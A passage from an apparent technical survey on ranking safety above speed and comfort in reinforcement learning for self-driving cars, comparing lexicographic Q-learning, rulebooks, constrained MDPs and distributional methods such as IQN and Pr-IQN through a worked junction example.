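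Ranking alone would not be enough, because a donkey that always preferred more food would never consider the thefts. Gábor and colleagues therefore cap the food score at the amount the donkey needs to survive. Many policies tie at the cap, and the number of stolen plates breaks the tie.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more general version called lexicographic Q-learning. The agent keeps a separate table of action values for each objective. At each step it does the following:

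1. It starts with all the actions available in the current state.
2. It finds the highest safety value among them and discards every action whose safety value is lower by more than a set tolerance.
3. It filters the remaining actions by speed in the same way, and then by comfort.
4. It picks at random from the actions that are left. Occasionally it tries any action at all, so that it keeps exploring.
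5. It observes a separate reward for each objective and updates each table.

The update resembles ordinary Q-learning, except that only some of the next actions count:

target for an objective = its reward + γ × its highest value among next actions that pass the filters for all higher objectives

Without that restriction, the speed table would give a delay of five seconds for a car approaching the junction, because going is the fastest option. But the safety filter will remove that option when the car arrives, so the correct delay is 15 seconds. Gábor and colleagues had already warned against this mistake.

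A tolerance is needed because learned values are rarely exactly equal. Suppose the car's safety estimates are −9.8 for going, −0.03 for the gentle wait and −0.01 for the hard one. With no tolerance, the car keeps only the hard wait because of a meaningless difference of 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.5, it keeps both waits. If their speed estimates are −15.1 and −14.9, it keeps both again and then chooses the gentle one for comfort. The 1998 algorithm is the special case with a tolerance of zero.

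Skalse and colleagues proved that their method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the states and actions are finite, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between any two actions' values on any objective. Read literally, the last condition excludes exact ties, so it makes sense only for actions whose values differ. They call it quite strong, since a designer generally can't know the smallest gap in advance, and a tolerance that is too wide lets small risks through. The method also offers no protection during training, when the agent still tries dangerous actions to learn about them.

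The early experimental evidence for ranking is weaker than it looks. Gábor and colleagues used a related method that also builds a model of the game to train programs to play noughts and crosses, with winning or drawing ranked first and finishing quickly second. After training against an opponent that moved at random, the program with ranked objectives avoided defeat in every ending it could reach, compared with 74% for a program trained only on the result. It also won in fewer moves, 3.28 on average instead of 4.19. But the second objective also made untried moves look attractive, so the program explored more. When the researchers gave the program trained only on the result a standard exploration method, it did about as well.

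### Leaving some rules unranked

A lexicographic order requires the designer to rank every pair of objectives, even those on which nobody has a firm view. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy relax this requirement in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), where they use a rulebook to specify what a car should do.

Each rule in a rulebook scores how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. The scores are graded because the car may have to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes.

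A preorder ranks the rules by priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-priority rule. When every pair of rules is strictly ranked, this is the ordinary lexicographic order.

Censi and colleagues give the example of a car with an obstacle ahead and four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
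|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Longer than a |
| c | No | Yes | No | Longer than b |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rule against blocked paths has the highest priority and the rule favouring short paths has the lowest. The rules about lanes and clearance come between them, and the designer hasn't ranked these two against each other. Path a comes last because it is the only blocked path. Path c ranks above d because it is shorter and the two are otherwise equal. Path b is unranked against both c and d because it does better on lanes but worse on clearance.

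Leaving a pair unranked doesn't mean that the two are equally good. If b were exactly as good as both c and d, then c and d would be equally good, but c is better than d. A rulebook with unranked pairs therefore gives up completeness, an axiom that Hausner kept.

A rulebook lets regulators fix only the priorities they agree on. Censi and colleagues prove that later changes won't reverse an earlier strict preference if developers use only three operations: ranking a pair of rules that had no ranking, adding a new rule below all the others, or merging rules of equal rank into one. For example, if lanes and clearance have no ranking, putting lanes first makes path b the best, while putting clearance first makes path c the best. Developers may merge rules with a weighted sum, so a rulebook can rank safety first and still trade travel time against comfort at a fixed rate in a lower rank.

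The freedom is temporary, though, because in the process that Censi and colleagues describe, developers keep resolving ambiguities until they have a total order for the car's planner to use. By then someone has made every choice that the regulators left open, including some with moral weight. For example, one of their rulebooks ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car would hit an obstacle in its lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle.

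A rulebook also ranks outcomes rather than gambles. At the junction, it ranks a clean crossing above waiting and waiting above a crash, but going may lead to either a clean crossing or a crash. To choose between going and waiting, the designer still needs a rule for comparing risks.

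## The case for treating safety as a limit

A simple rule for comparing risks is to cap them. The designer decides how often the car may crash, and the car drives as quickly and smoothly as it can without exceeding that rate. This is a constrained MDP:

maximise the expected score for speed and comfort, while expected crashes ≤ limit

OpenAI argues for limits in *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing safe learning. Its example is a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is fixed and the fares are high enough, the car may earn most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. OpenAI proposes that the designer instead pick an acceptable collision rate and let the training process raise the fine until the car meets it.

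The designer still has to decide what crash rate is acceptable, but a rate of 0.5% means the same thing on every road. Whether a penalty of 1,000 points is large enough depends on how long the waits are.

### Letting training set the penalty

The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, λ. At any moment the agent is learning from an ordinary weighted sum:

reward = speed and comfort − λ × crashes

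After each round of driving, the training program compares the crash rate with the limit and changes the weight:

new λ = old λ + step size × (crash rate − limit), or 0 if that is negative

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. The penalty rises while the car crashes too often and can fall once the car is cautious enough.

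Treating safety as a limit means the designer doesn't have to guess how large a penalty will keep the car cautious. When longer waits make a larger penalty necessary, the penalty is adjusted during training.

### A car that goes half the time

Suppose the limit at the junction is a crash risk of 0.5%, half the risk of going. If the car goes on a share x of its visits and waits gently on the rest, then

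crash risk = 0.01x

speed score = −15 + 10.05x

The speed score improves the more often the car goes, so the car should go as often as the limit allows, which is half the time. Its score then averages −9.975, compared with −15 if it always waits. Always going would average −4.95 but would break the limit.

No fixed penalty λ makes this half-and-half policy the single best choice. Going gains 10.05 points on speed but adds 0.01λ in expected penalties, so the car always goes when λ is below 1,005 and always waits when λ is above it. At exactly 1,005, going, waiting and every mixture of the two score the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the half-and-half policy to one that goes every time and crashes twice as often as the limit permits.

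Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, at a penalty of 1,005, only the half-and-half policy keeps the penalty unchanged. The update would raise λ if the car went more often and lower it if the car went less often.

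*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a patrol task. An agent moves between a base and two outposts. It must spend at least a third of its time at each outpost and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can do this by tossing a coin at every step to choose between the two available moves. With fixed weights on the outposts, the agent either spends half its time at the base and neglects at least one outpost, or stays permanently at the outpost with the larger weight. If both outposts have a weight of 1, the same as the base, every policy scores the same.

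An adjustable multiplier does better, although it makes the car alternate between two extremes. Suppose λ starts at 1,000 at the junction, the step size is 2,000 and each round is long enough to measure the crash rate exactly. In the first round the car goes on every visit, so the crash rate is 1% and λ rises by 2,000 × 0.005, or 10, to 1,010. In the next round the car waits on every visit, so the crash rate is zero and λ falls back to 1,000. The cycle then repeats, and the crash rate averages 0.5%.

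Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this works in general. If at least one policy meets the requirements with room to spare, the agent's actions satisfy them in the long run, and smaller steps bring its reward closer to the best possible. But the guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, so any single policy along the way may be bad. A designer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets a car that always goes or always waits.

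They remedy this by continuing to update λ after training and including it in the state. The agent learns beforehand how to act at every value of λ, and λ then records how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements. They tested this on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs. In a car, the same method would make decisions at junctions depend on the risks the car had taken recently, so a passenger who got in after a cautious stretch would be more likely to get a risky crossing.

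### Keeping to the limit during training

The car can crash while the multiplier is still rising to the level that makes it drive carefully. If λ started at zero in the junction example, the car would not wait on any visit until 101 rounds had passed. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the usual update as a controller that responds only to accumulated error, which makes it overshoot and oscillate. They reduced the oscillation by adding terms for the current error and its rate of change, a standard technique in control engineering.

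Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, even with that fix, results depend heavily on the value of the multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the problem to an abrupt switch in the best multiplier. For any fixed policy, the best multiplier is as large as possible if the policy exceeds the limit and zero if it stays below. The paper replaces this switch with a penalty that varies smoothly with the policy's average cost.

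Its guarantees also cover agents that earn a bonus for varying their actions. When policies would otherwise score equally, this bonus favours those that mix actions. If the car at the junction could only go or wait gently, the bonus would make going half the time the single best policy at a penalty of 1,005. A fixed weight can therefore produce the mixture if the designer adds the bonus and knows the right weight.

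The relative speeds at which the multiplier and the policy change also matter. Szepesvári simulated a problem much like the junction, with one state and two actions, in which the agent had to choose the costlier action at least half the time. When the multiplier changed quickly and the policy slowly, the policy settled at one half, though it took a long time. When he swapped the speeds, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He observed that nearly all the papers using two speeds had chosen this second version, which fails.

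### Rolling dice in traffic

Even a perfectly trained car would choose at random at this junction, and Szepesvári doubts that people would accept this in applications such as autonomous driving. Engineers could record the random numbers so that an investigator could reproduce the decision, but they would still have to explain to an injured cyclist why the car went this time when it had waited the time before.

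The objection is narrow, because a problem with one limit always has a best policy that randomises in at most one state, and each further limit adds at most one more. But if randomising were forbidden altogether, the car would have to wait at the junction every time and lose about five points per visit. In larger problems, even finding out whether any policy that never randomises meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

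A limit on the average also lets safe driving in one place offset danger in another. Suppose only half of all drives pass the junction and the others carry no risk. The car can then go every time, because the crash rate over all drives is still 0.5%. But everyone who crosses the junction faces a 1% risk. If every drive passed it, the car could go only half the time. So the right action at the junction depends on where other people are driving. Strict ranking avoids this because, under it, some policy with one fixed action per state is best from every starting point.

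### Limit, penalty and ranking side by side

Shakerinava and colleagues compare the three approaches using an agent that has to reach a target near an unsafe region. Its cost is the length of its path, and its risk is the share of the path that lies inside the region. The agent goes around the region under strict ranking and cuts through its edge under a penalty. A limit can produce either path, depending on how much risk it allows, and a limit of zero gives the same path as strict ranking.

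The junction shows the same pattern:

| Approach | Best policy | Crash risk | Speed score | Axioms broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1,000 | Always go | 1% | −4.95 | None |
| Limit of 0.5% | Go half the time, otherwise wait gently | 0.5% | −9.975 | Independence and continuity |
| Strict ranking | Always wait gently | 0 | −15 | Continuity |

A limit breaks independence because mixing two options with the same third option can reverse their order. Going exceeds the limit, so waiting is better. But a half-and-half mix of going and waiting has a crash risk of exactly 0.5%, which the limit allows, and it is quicker than always waiting. Mixing waiting with itself is still always waiting, so the mix that includes going is now the better option.

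A limit violates continuity because preferences jump at the threshold. A clean crossing with a 0.5% chance of a crash is better than a 15-second wait, and one with a 0.51% chance is worse, so there is no risk at which the two are equally good. Strict ranking has a similar jump at zero risk. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the need for random choices and the dependence on starting points to constrained MDPs violating independence as well as continuity.

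A limit of zero gives the same result as strict ranking only if some policy carries no risk. If waiting were the safest option but still carried a 0.01% chance of being hit from behind, every option would break the limit, while a car using strict ranking would still wait. A positive limit gives the car no reason to be safer than the limit requires. With a limit of 0.5%, the car would have no preference between two equally quick and comfortable routes with crash risks of 0.1% and 0.4%.

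Szepesvári thinks constrained MDPs show that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with limits. He still considers research on single rewards useful, because an agent with a multiplier is still learning from a single reward whose weights keep changing.

### LexiSafe: a ranking in name, a limit in practice

Some methods that claim to rank safety first in fact enforce a limit. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, present a method for learning from recorded data, so that the agent never has to try anything dangerous during training. It has two stages:

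1. The agent learns to make the expected safety cost as low as possible, while staying close to the behaviour in the recordings.
2. The same network then learns to maximise reward. A Lagrange multiplier penalises safety costs and rises whenever the estimated cost exceeds a budget.

Under a strict ranking, the second stage could choose only among the policies that tied for the lowest cost in the first. LexiSafe's definition instead allows any policy within the budget. With a budget of 0.5% at the junction, the first stage would teach the car to wait, and the second would teach it to go half the time.

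Yang and colleagues prove two main guarantees, assuming the recordings cover the situations the trained agent will meet. With high probability, the first-stage policy exceeds the budget by no more than a certain error, and the second-stage policy earns a reward within a similar error of the best possible. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, and doubling the number of steps the agent looks ahead takes about sixteen times as much. However, the safety guarantee applies to the first-stage policy, while a designer would deploy the second-stage one. The theorems don't bound how much safety the agent loses as it learns to earn more reward.

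In the experiments, the final policies did stay within budget. The researchers tested LexiSafe on 12 simulated robot tasks, in which a cost of 1 means that the agent has used its whole budget. These are its average results beside those of the two rival methods that also stayed within budget on every task:

| Method | Reward, Safety Gymnasium (5 tasks) | Cost | Reward, Bullet Safety Gym (7 tasks) | Cost |
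|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

LexiSafe earned the highest average reward on both sets of tasks. It won by the benchmark's standard, which counts any cost below 1 as safe, but a strict ranking of safety above reward would put it last of the three methods. On a task in which a car drives in circles, LexiSafe earned a reward of 0.71 with a cost of 0.58, while LSPC-O earned 0.72 with a cost of 0.04.

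Yang and colleagues also ran a version with several safety costs in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They ranked crashes above speeding and both above reward, then swapped the order of the two safety costs. Both times, the agent brought the higher-ranked cost under its threshold, then the other, and only then increased its reward. For comparison, they trained agents on a weighted sum with crash weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. None of these agents was satisfactory, and increasing the crash weight did not reliably reduce violations.

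This comparison is evidence against fixed weights, at least for learning from recordings. It is weaker evidence for ranking, because LexiSafe also had multipliers that adjusted during training and the weighted agents did not. A fairer test would have compared LexiSafe with an agent that had the same multipliers but only one stage of training.

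## The case for keeping the whole distribution of returns

Weighted sums, strict rankings and limits are all ways to evaluate actions using averages. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns the whole distribution of returns for each action. At the junction, going and waiting gently have almost the same average return, but only going has a 1% chance of returning −1000. An agent that learns this difference might be able to put safety first even though its reward is a single number.

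### How an agent learns a distribution

Researchers have studied return distributions since the 1970s, mostly for special purposes such as avoiding risk. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the distribution should be the main thing an agent learns. Their method rests on an equation that resembles the one for averages:

return from this step = reward + γ × return from the next step

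Here both returns are random, and the equation means that the two sides have the same distribution. To use it, the agent takes the distribution of returns from the next state, multiplies every return by γ and adds the reward. If several next states are possible, it mixes their distributions in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose there is no discounting, and the car loses three seconds at a red light and then goes at the junction. Every return drops by 3, so the new distribution has a 99% chance of −8 and a 1% chance of −1003.

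For a fixed policy, repeating this step brings any initial guess closer to the true distribution. Bellemare and colleagues proved that when the agent is also looking for the best policy, the averages still converge but the distributions may not, because two actions with nearly equal averages can have very different distributions. At the junction, an error of 0.05 points is enough to switch the car between a certain −15 and a gamble that may return −1000.

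Learning the distribution makes the car more careful only if the designer also changes the rule for choosing actions. *OrderGrad* (2026) points out that agents that learn a distribution may still choose the action with the highest average. A car that did this would go every time at the junction.

### Storing the distribution as quantiles

A distribution can have any shape, so a program has to store an approximation. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, store N return values for each action, each representing an equal share of the probability. The values are quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies, and this method uses the midpoints of N equal shares:

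1/(2N), 3/(2N), 5/(2N), …

With five quantiles, the levels are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The QR-DQN neural network outputs N numbers for each action, while an ordinary Q-learning network outputs one.

Training nudges each number up or down. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, give the rule for a quantile at level τ (tau), where α (alpha) is the step size:

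- If the return is at or above the current estimate, raise the estimate by α × τ.
- If the return is below the current estimate, lower it by α × (1 − τ).

The estimate settles when a share τ of the returns falls below it. For the median, τ is 50%, so the upward and downward steps are the same size and the estimate settles where half the returns lie on each side.

With 200 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.25%. Suppose the estimate at this level for going is −500. In a hundred visits, the one crash lowers it by 0.9975α, while the 99 safe crossings raise it by about 0.25α in total. The estimate therefore keeps falling until it reaches −1000, the correct value. It may fall slowly, because the size of each update depends on whether the return is below the estimate, not how far below, so a crash that scores −1000 moves the estimate no further than one that scores −501.

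In practice, the agent updates its estimates before the drive ends. It adds the latest reward to the discounted quantiles of the next state and treats the results as sample returns. Rowland and colleagues proved that this procedure converges for a fixed policy.

On 57 Atari games, QR-DQN reached a median of 211% of the human score, compared with 79% for DQN, a standard network that learns only average returns. Both chose actions by average return, so the result shows that learning distributions can improve performance, but not that it makes an agent more careful.

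QR-DQN fixes its quantile levels before training. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) removed this restriction with a network, IQN, that takes the level as an extra input. The designer can then request any quantile, such as the 1% or 0.01% quantile. Researchers still build on IQN, as in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026).

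### Reading a ranking from one return

At the junction, a crash returns −1000 and nothing else returns less than −17. A threshold of −500 therefore separates crashes from everything else. The chance of a return below −500 is the crash risk, and the remaining returns depend only on speed and comfort:

| Action | Average return | Chance of a return below −500 | Average of the remaining returns |
|---|---|---|---|
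| Go now | −14.95 | 1% | −5 |
| Wait, gentle stop | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| Wait, hard stop | −17 | 0 | −17 |

The designer can tell the agent to compare actions by the chance of a return below −500 and to use the average of the remaining returns only to break ties. This gives the same order as strict ranking using one scalar reward.

The method avoids the main weakness of the weighted sum, which needs an ever larger crash penalty as crashes become rarer. With a threshold, a penalty of 1,000 is enough at every level of risk. If the risk is 0.1%, going has an average return of −5.995, far better than waiting. But the car waits, because going has a 0.1% chance of a return below the threshold of −500 and waiting has none. A penalty of 50 would also work, with a threshold of −30.

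The reward is a single number, but the agent compares actions by two numbers that it calculates from the distribution of returns. This is consistent with the proof that no formula can reduce a strict ranking to one number. The two numbers produce the same ranking as the two-part utility of Shakerinava and colleagues, which also puts the probability of safety first.

The designer still has to know how low the return from a safe drive can be. If heavy traffic lengthened the wait to an hour, waiting would return −3600, and the agent would treat it as a certain crash. The designer could prevent this by raising the penalty to 10,000 and moving the threshold to −5000. That requires estimating the longest possible delay, which is easier than estimating the smallest difference in risk that the car will ever face.

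### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a more common way to use the lower tail of a distribution, where the worst returns lie. It is the average return in the worst share of cases, and the designer chooses the share. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) uses it to train agents to avoid rare disasters. If the share is 10%, the worst tenth of cases for going contains the 1% that end in a crash and another 9% that return −5:

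CVaR of going = (0.01 × (−1000) + 0.09 × (−5)) / 0.10 = −104.5

Both waits have the same return every time, so their CVaRs are −15 and −17, and the car waits gently.

However, CVaR doesn't give a strict ranking. Looking only at the worst tenth of cases multiplies the crash risk by ten. If the true risk is 0.1%, the worst tenth contains a 1% risk and averages −14.95, so the car goes. If q is the share of worst cases considered and p is the crash risk, the penalty has to exceed 5 + 10q/p to keep the car from going. This threshold is lower than the one for the ordinary average, but it still grows without limit as p shrinks.

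A very small share causes a different problem. If the share is 1%, an action with a 1% crash risk and an action with a 20% risk both have a CVaR of −1000, so the agent has no reason to choose the safer one.

CVaR also violates the independence axiom. When CVaR is the average over the worst 10% of outcomes, waiting scores higher than going. But if both options also carry a 10% chance that the car will crash whatever it does, the worst 10% of outcomes are all crashes for both options, so they tie.

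An agent with an IQN can estimate CVaR by drawing quantile levels at random between 0 and the chosen share, instead of between 0 and 100%. Dabney and colleagues tried this on six Atari games with a share of 10%. The cautious agent scored much higher on two games than an agent that used the ordinary average, and somewhat lower on two others. The researchers could not explain the improvement, but suggested that caution may help an agent survive longer and so collect more points.

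Abouelazm and colleagues later objected that CVaR still reduces the distribution to one number, and their driving agent compares whole distributions instead. CVaR is also hard to optimise. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade showed in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that ordinary dynamic programming can't optimise it exactly. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues found in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) that dynamic programming can do this if the state also records past rewards.

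### Discounting mixes crashes with delays

The threshold at −500 works because the junction example has no discounting. With γ at 0.99, a crash at step 300 lowers the return by 1000 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 49 points. From step 69 onwards, a crash lowers the return by less than 500 points, so the return may no longer fall below the threshold.

An ordinary slow trip can produce the same return. Suppose each step lasts one second and the car spends its first 67 seconds at a red light, losing a point a second. After discounting, the delay lowers the return by about 49 points. An agent that has only the return can't tell this safe drive from one that runs smoothly for five minutes and then ends in a crash.

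Moving the threshold doesn't help. At −40, it would count the red light as a crash, and at −60 it would miss the crash at step 300. The designer could raise the penalty, but would have to multiply it by about 20 for a crash at step 300 to count as 1,000 points, and by about 400 for a crash at step 600. The simplest solution is not to discount, which is possible if drives have a maximum length.

### Rare crashes can vanish

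Dabney and colleagues used 32 quantiles in one experiment, a small maze with random winds. The lowest of the 32 levels is 1/64, or 1.56%. At the junction, only 1% of the returns from going are crashes, which is below the lowest level, so all 32 quantiles are −5 and the stored distribution contains no crash.

A finer set of quantiles would include the crash, though not always with the right probability:

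| Number of quantiles | Lowest level | Quantiles at −1000 | Stored crash risk | Stored average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.56% | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 51 | 0.98% | 1 | 1.96% | −24.51 |
| 200 | 0.25% | 2 | 1% | −14.95 |

With 32 quantiles, even an agent that chooses by the average does worse than one that never learned a distribution, because it estimates the average for going as −5 instead of −14.95. Raising the crash penalty to a million would not change this estimate, since none of the 32 quantiles falls on a crash. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives a general limit on this error. The limit shrinks as the number of quantiles grows but increases with the range of the rewards, which a large crash penalty widens. In the paper's experiments with random outcomes, however, learning 128 quantiles often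 gave more accurate averages after 1,000 updates than learning the average directly.

The loss can also build up over a drive. If the car goes at ten such junctions in a row, its total risk of a crash is 9.6%, which 32 quantiles could easily represent. But the agent learns one step at a time and drops the 1% risk at each junction before passing the distribution back to the previous junction, so the stored risk at the start of the drive is still zero.

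The agent needs more than 1/(2p) evenly spaced quantiles to register a crash risk of p, which is more than 500 for a risk of 0.1% and more than 500,000 for a risk of one in a million. Rarer crashes therefore require more quantiles, much as they require a larger penalty in a weighted sum.

IQN has no fixed lowest level, but it can still miss a rare crash when choosing an action. Dabney and colleagues' agent estimates each action's average return from 32 quantiles at random levels. Even if the network has learned the distribution perfectly, there is a 72% chance (0.99³²) that none of the 32 levels falls in the lowest 1%, where the crash lies. The average for going is then −5 and the car goes, whereas if one level falls there, the average is about −36 and the car waits. Drawing levels only from the lowest tenth reduces the chance of missing the crash to about 3%, but at a junction with a 0.1%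 risk the chance is 72% again.

More quantiles also require more data. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of quantiles to updates, so an agent with four times as many quantiles needs about four times as much experience to reach the same accuracy. The theorem assumes that rewards vary smoothly, and a fixed crash penalty violates that assumption.

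### A separate crash signal

A designer who can detect crashes can give the agent a separate safety signal instead of inferring crashes from a combined return. The signal is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so its average is the crash risk. At the junction, the average for going is 0.01, which means a 1% chance of a 1 and a 99% chance of a 0.

Because the signal has only two values, its average determines the whole distribution, so storing the distribution adds no information. Storing it as 32 quantiles can even lose information, because all 32 would be 0. An agent that keeps a separate average for each objective, like the one designed by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, can rank actions by this signal without a threshold or quantiles.

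The average crash signal equals the probability of a crash only if the signal is undiscounted and counts at most one crash per drive. With γ at 0.99, an immediate 1% risk of a crash averages 0.01, and a 2% risk 70 steps later averages 0.0099, so the second looks slightly safer although it is twice as likely to end in a crash. Keeping the whole distribution would reveal the difference, but so would removing the discount.

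### Chance and lack of data

The distribution of returns describes how much they vary by chance, not how well the agent knows the environment. Bellemare and colleagues warn against reading a wide distribution as a sign that the agent is unsure, or a narrow one as a sign that it knows what will happen.

Suppose the car has gone at the junction 50 times without crashing. If the crash risk is 1% per crossing, this will happen about 60% of the time. The agent's data for going contain only returns of −5, so its learned distribution is a single value, just as it would be after a million safe crossings. But 50 safe crossings are weak evidence, because even a crash risk of 5.8% would leave a 5% chance of such a run.

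A ranking based on the distribution of returns can't make the car cautious in unfamiliar situations. If the car has never experienced a crash at the junction, it will rank driving on as the best option. A designer who wants caution in such situations therefore needs a separate estimate of how reliable the learned values are.

### When a distribution helps

Keeping the whole distribution of returns is useful when the designer has only a combined score, for example because a simulator reports one total or old recordings don't list crashes separately. The agent can recover the crash risk from it if the returns are undiscounted, every crash scores below every safe drive, and the quantiles in the lower tail are close enough together.

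The whole distribution is also useful when crashes vary in severity. Suppose the car can use either of two gaps in the traffic, each with a 1% crash risk and a return of −5 otherwise. At the first gap, every crash scores −1000. At the second, nine crashes in ten score −600 and the tenth scores −4600. Both gaps have the same crash risk and an average crash score of −1000, so a yes-or-no crash signal, the average crash severity and the overall average return are the same for both. But the distributions differ in the worst 0.1% of cases, where the return is −1000 at the first gap and −4600 at the second.

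If harm falls into a few known categories, the designer can instead add a yes-or-no signal for each, such as one for any crash and another for a serious crash. A distribution is more helpful when severity varies continuously, as it does with impact speed, or when harm adds up over a drive. For instance, the chance that several minor impacts together exceed a limit can't be found by adding up a separate score for each impact.

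The agent still has to learn about severe crashes from very few examples. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) observes that many distributional methods work well with enough data, but that researchers have paid little attention to extremely rare disasters. Extreme value theory uses statistics on bad but less rare outcomes to estimate the far tail of a distribution. *EX-DRL* (2024) fits a curve from this theory to the worst returns, which improves the estimates of extreme quantiles without storing more quantiles. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) extends a related method to neural network policies.

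For a car, this would mean using minor collisions to estimate the risk of serious ones. The estimate is reliable only if the two follow the same pattern. At the junction, no outcome lies between −17 and −1000, so an agent that has never crashed there has nothing to extrapolate from.

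## A driving agent that ranks objectives using return distributions

In March 2026, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues introduced Pr-IQN, a driving agent that ranks its objectives and learns a return distribution for each one. They wanted the ranking to stop the car from trading safety for speed, and the distributions to give it more information about risky actions than averages can. In simulated traffic, Pr-IQN crashed less often than agents that learned from a weighted sum. But its rule for comparing distributions reduces to comparing their averages, so the distributions may have contributed little.

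### Adding a preorder to the decision problem

A multi-objective MDP gives the agent a list of rewards at each step, one per objective, but no rule for choosing between the objectives. Abouelazm and colleagues add a preorder over the objectives, as rulebooks do, and call the result a preordered multi-objective MDP. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) defines a preorder as a relation in which everything ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

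These conditions allow two objectives to be related in three ways. One may outrank the other, as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly. They may rank equally, which Wongpiromsarn suggests for staying within the drivable area and following the lane direction. Or they may not be ranked against each other, as with the safety of property and the safety of animals.

Pr-IQN has five objectives, from highest to lowest:

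1. Safety: the car should not collide or leave the road.
2. Risk: it should keep its distance from other vehicles and obstacles, so that near misses count even when nothing is hit.
3. Lane keeping.
4. Progress: it should advance along its route at close to a target speed.
5. Comfort.

The main version ranks all five in this order. Another version leaves risk and lane keeping unranked against each other, with both below safety and above progress.

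The agent's neural network has a shared part that processes a camera image, a laser scan of the surroundings and the car's own motion, followed by a separate output head for each objective. Each head works like an IQN, a network that estimates the return at any requested quantile level, so the agent can estimate the range of safety outcomes for an action separately from speed and comfort. Each action combines a target speed with a position in the lane, and a conventional planner turns these into a path.

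### From five distributions to one action

Pr-IQN works down the hierarchy and removes actions as it goes. For each objective, it does the following:

1. It starts with the actions that survived the objectives directly above. For safety, it starts with every action.
2. It carries over any verdict that a higher objective has already reached on a pair of actions. If braking has beaten accelerating on safety, no lower objective can reopen the question.
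3. It compares the remaining pairs using a rule called Quantile Dominance. If the difference between two actions is within the tolerance, they stay tied.
4. It removes every action that another surviving action beats. The researchers call the actions that are left the optimal subset for that objective.

When the agent has finished with comfort, it picks at random from the actions that remain.

Risk and lane keeping can conflict, and neither outranks the other. Suppose moving left is better than moving right on risk but worse on lane keeping. The algorithm marks the two actions as incomparable, and neither removes the other. It doesn't use progress to decide between them, because it applies progress only to pairs that have no result from the higher objectives, and "incomparable" counts as a result. If both actions remain at the end, the agent chooses between them at random.

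The ranking also changes how the agent learns. The original IQN of Dabney and colleagues calculates its training target from the best next action among all those available. Pr-IQN chooses only from each objective's optimal subset, much like the lexicographic Q-learning of Skalse, Hammond and colleagues. It takes the action with the highest average return for that objective and uses quantiles of this return to train the corresponding head.

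However, this change does not directly affect the safety head. The action with the highest average safety is always in the safety subset, so the safety head gets the same target with or without the restriction. Only the lower heads' targets depend on which actions are left after applying the objectives above them.

### What Quantile Dominance measures

Abouelazm and colleagues present Quantile Dominance, which compares distributions without reducing each to a single statistic. The rule builds a reference profile from the best value any action achieves at each quantile level, then measures how far each action falls short of this profile.

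Write zₖ(a) for the normalised value of action a at the k-th of N quantile levels. Normalising puts an objective's returns on a common scale, so that one tolerance can serve for objectives with different units. The reference value at level k is

zₖ* = the largest zₖ(a) among the actions under comparison

The distance from the reference is a Wasserstein distance, a measure that compares two distributions quantile by quantile. In its simplest form, it is the average absolute difference:

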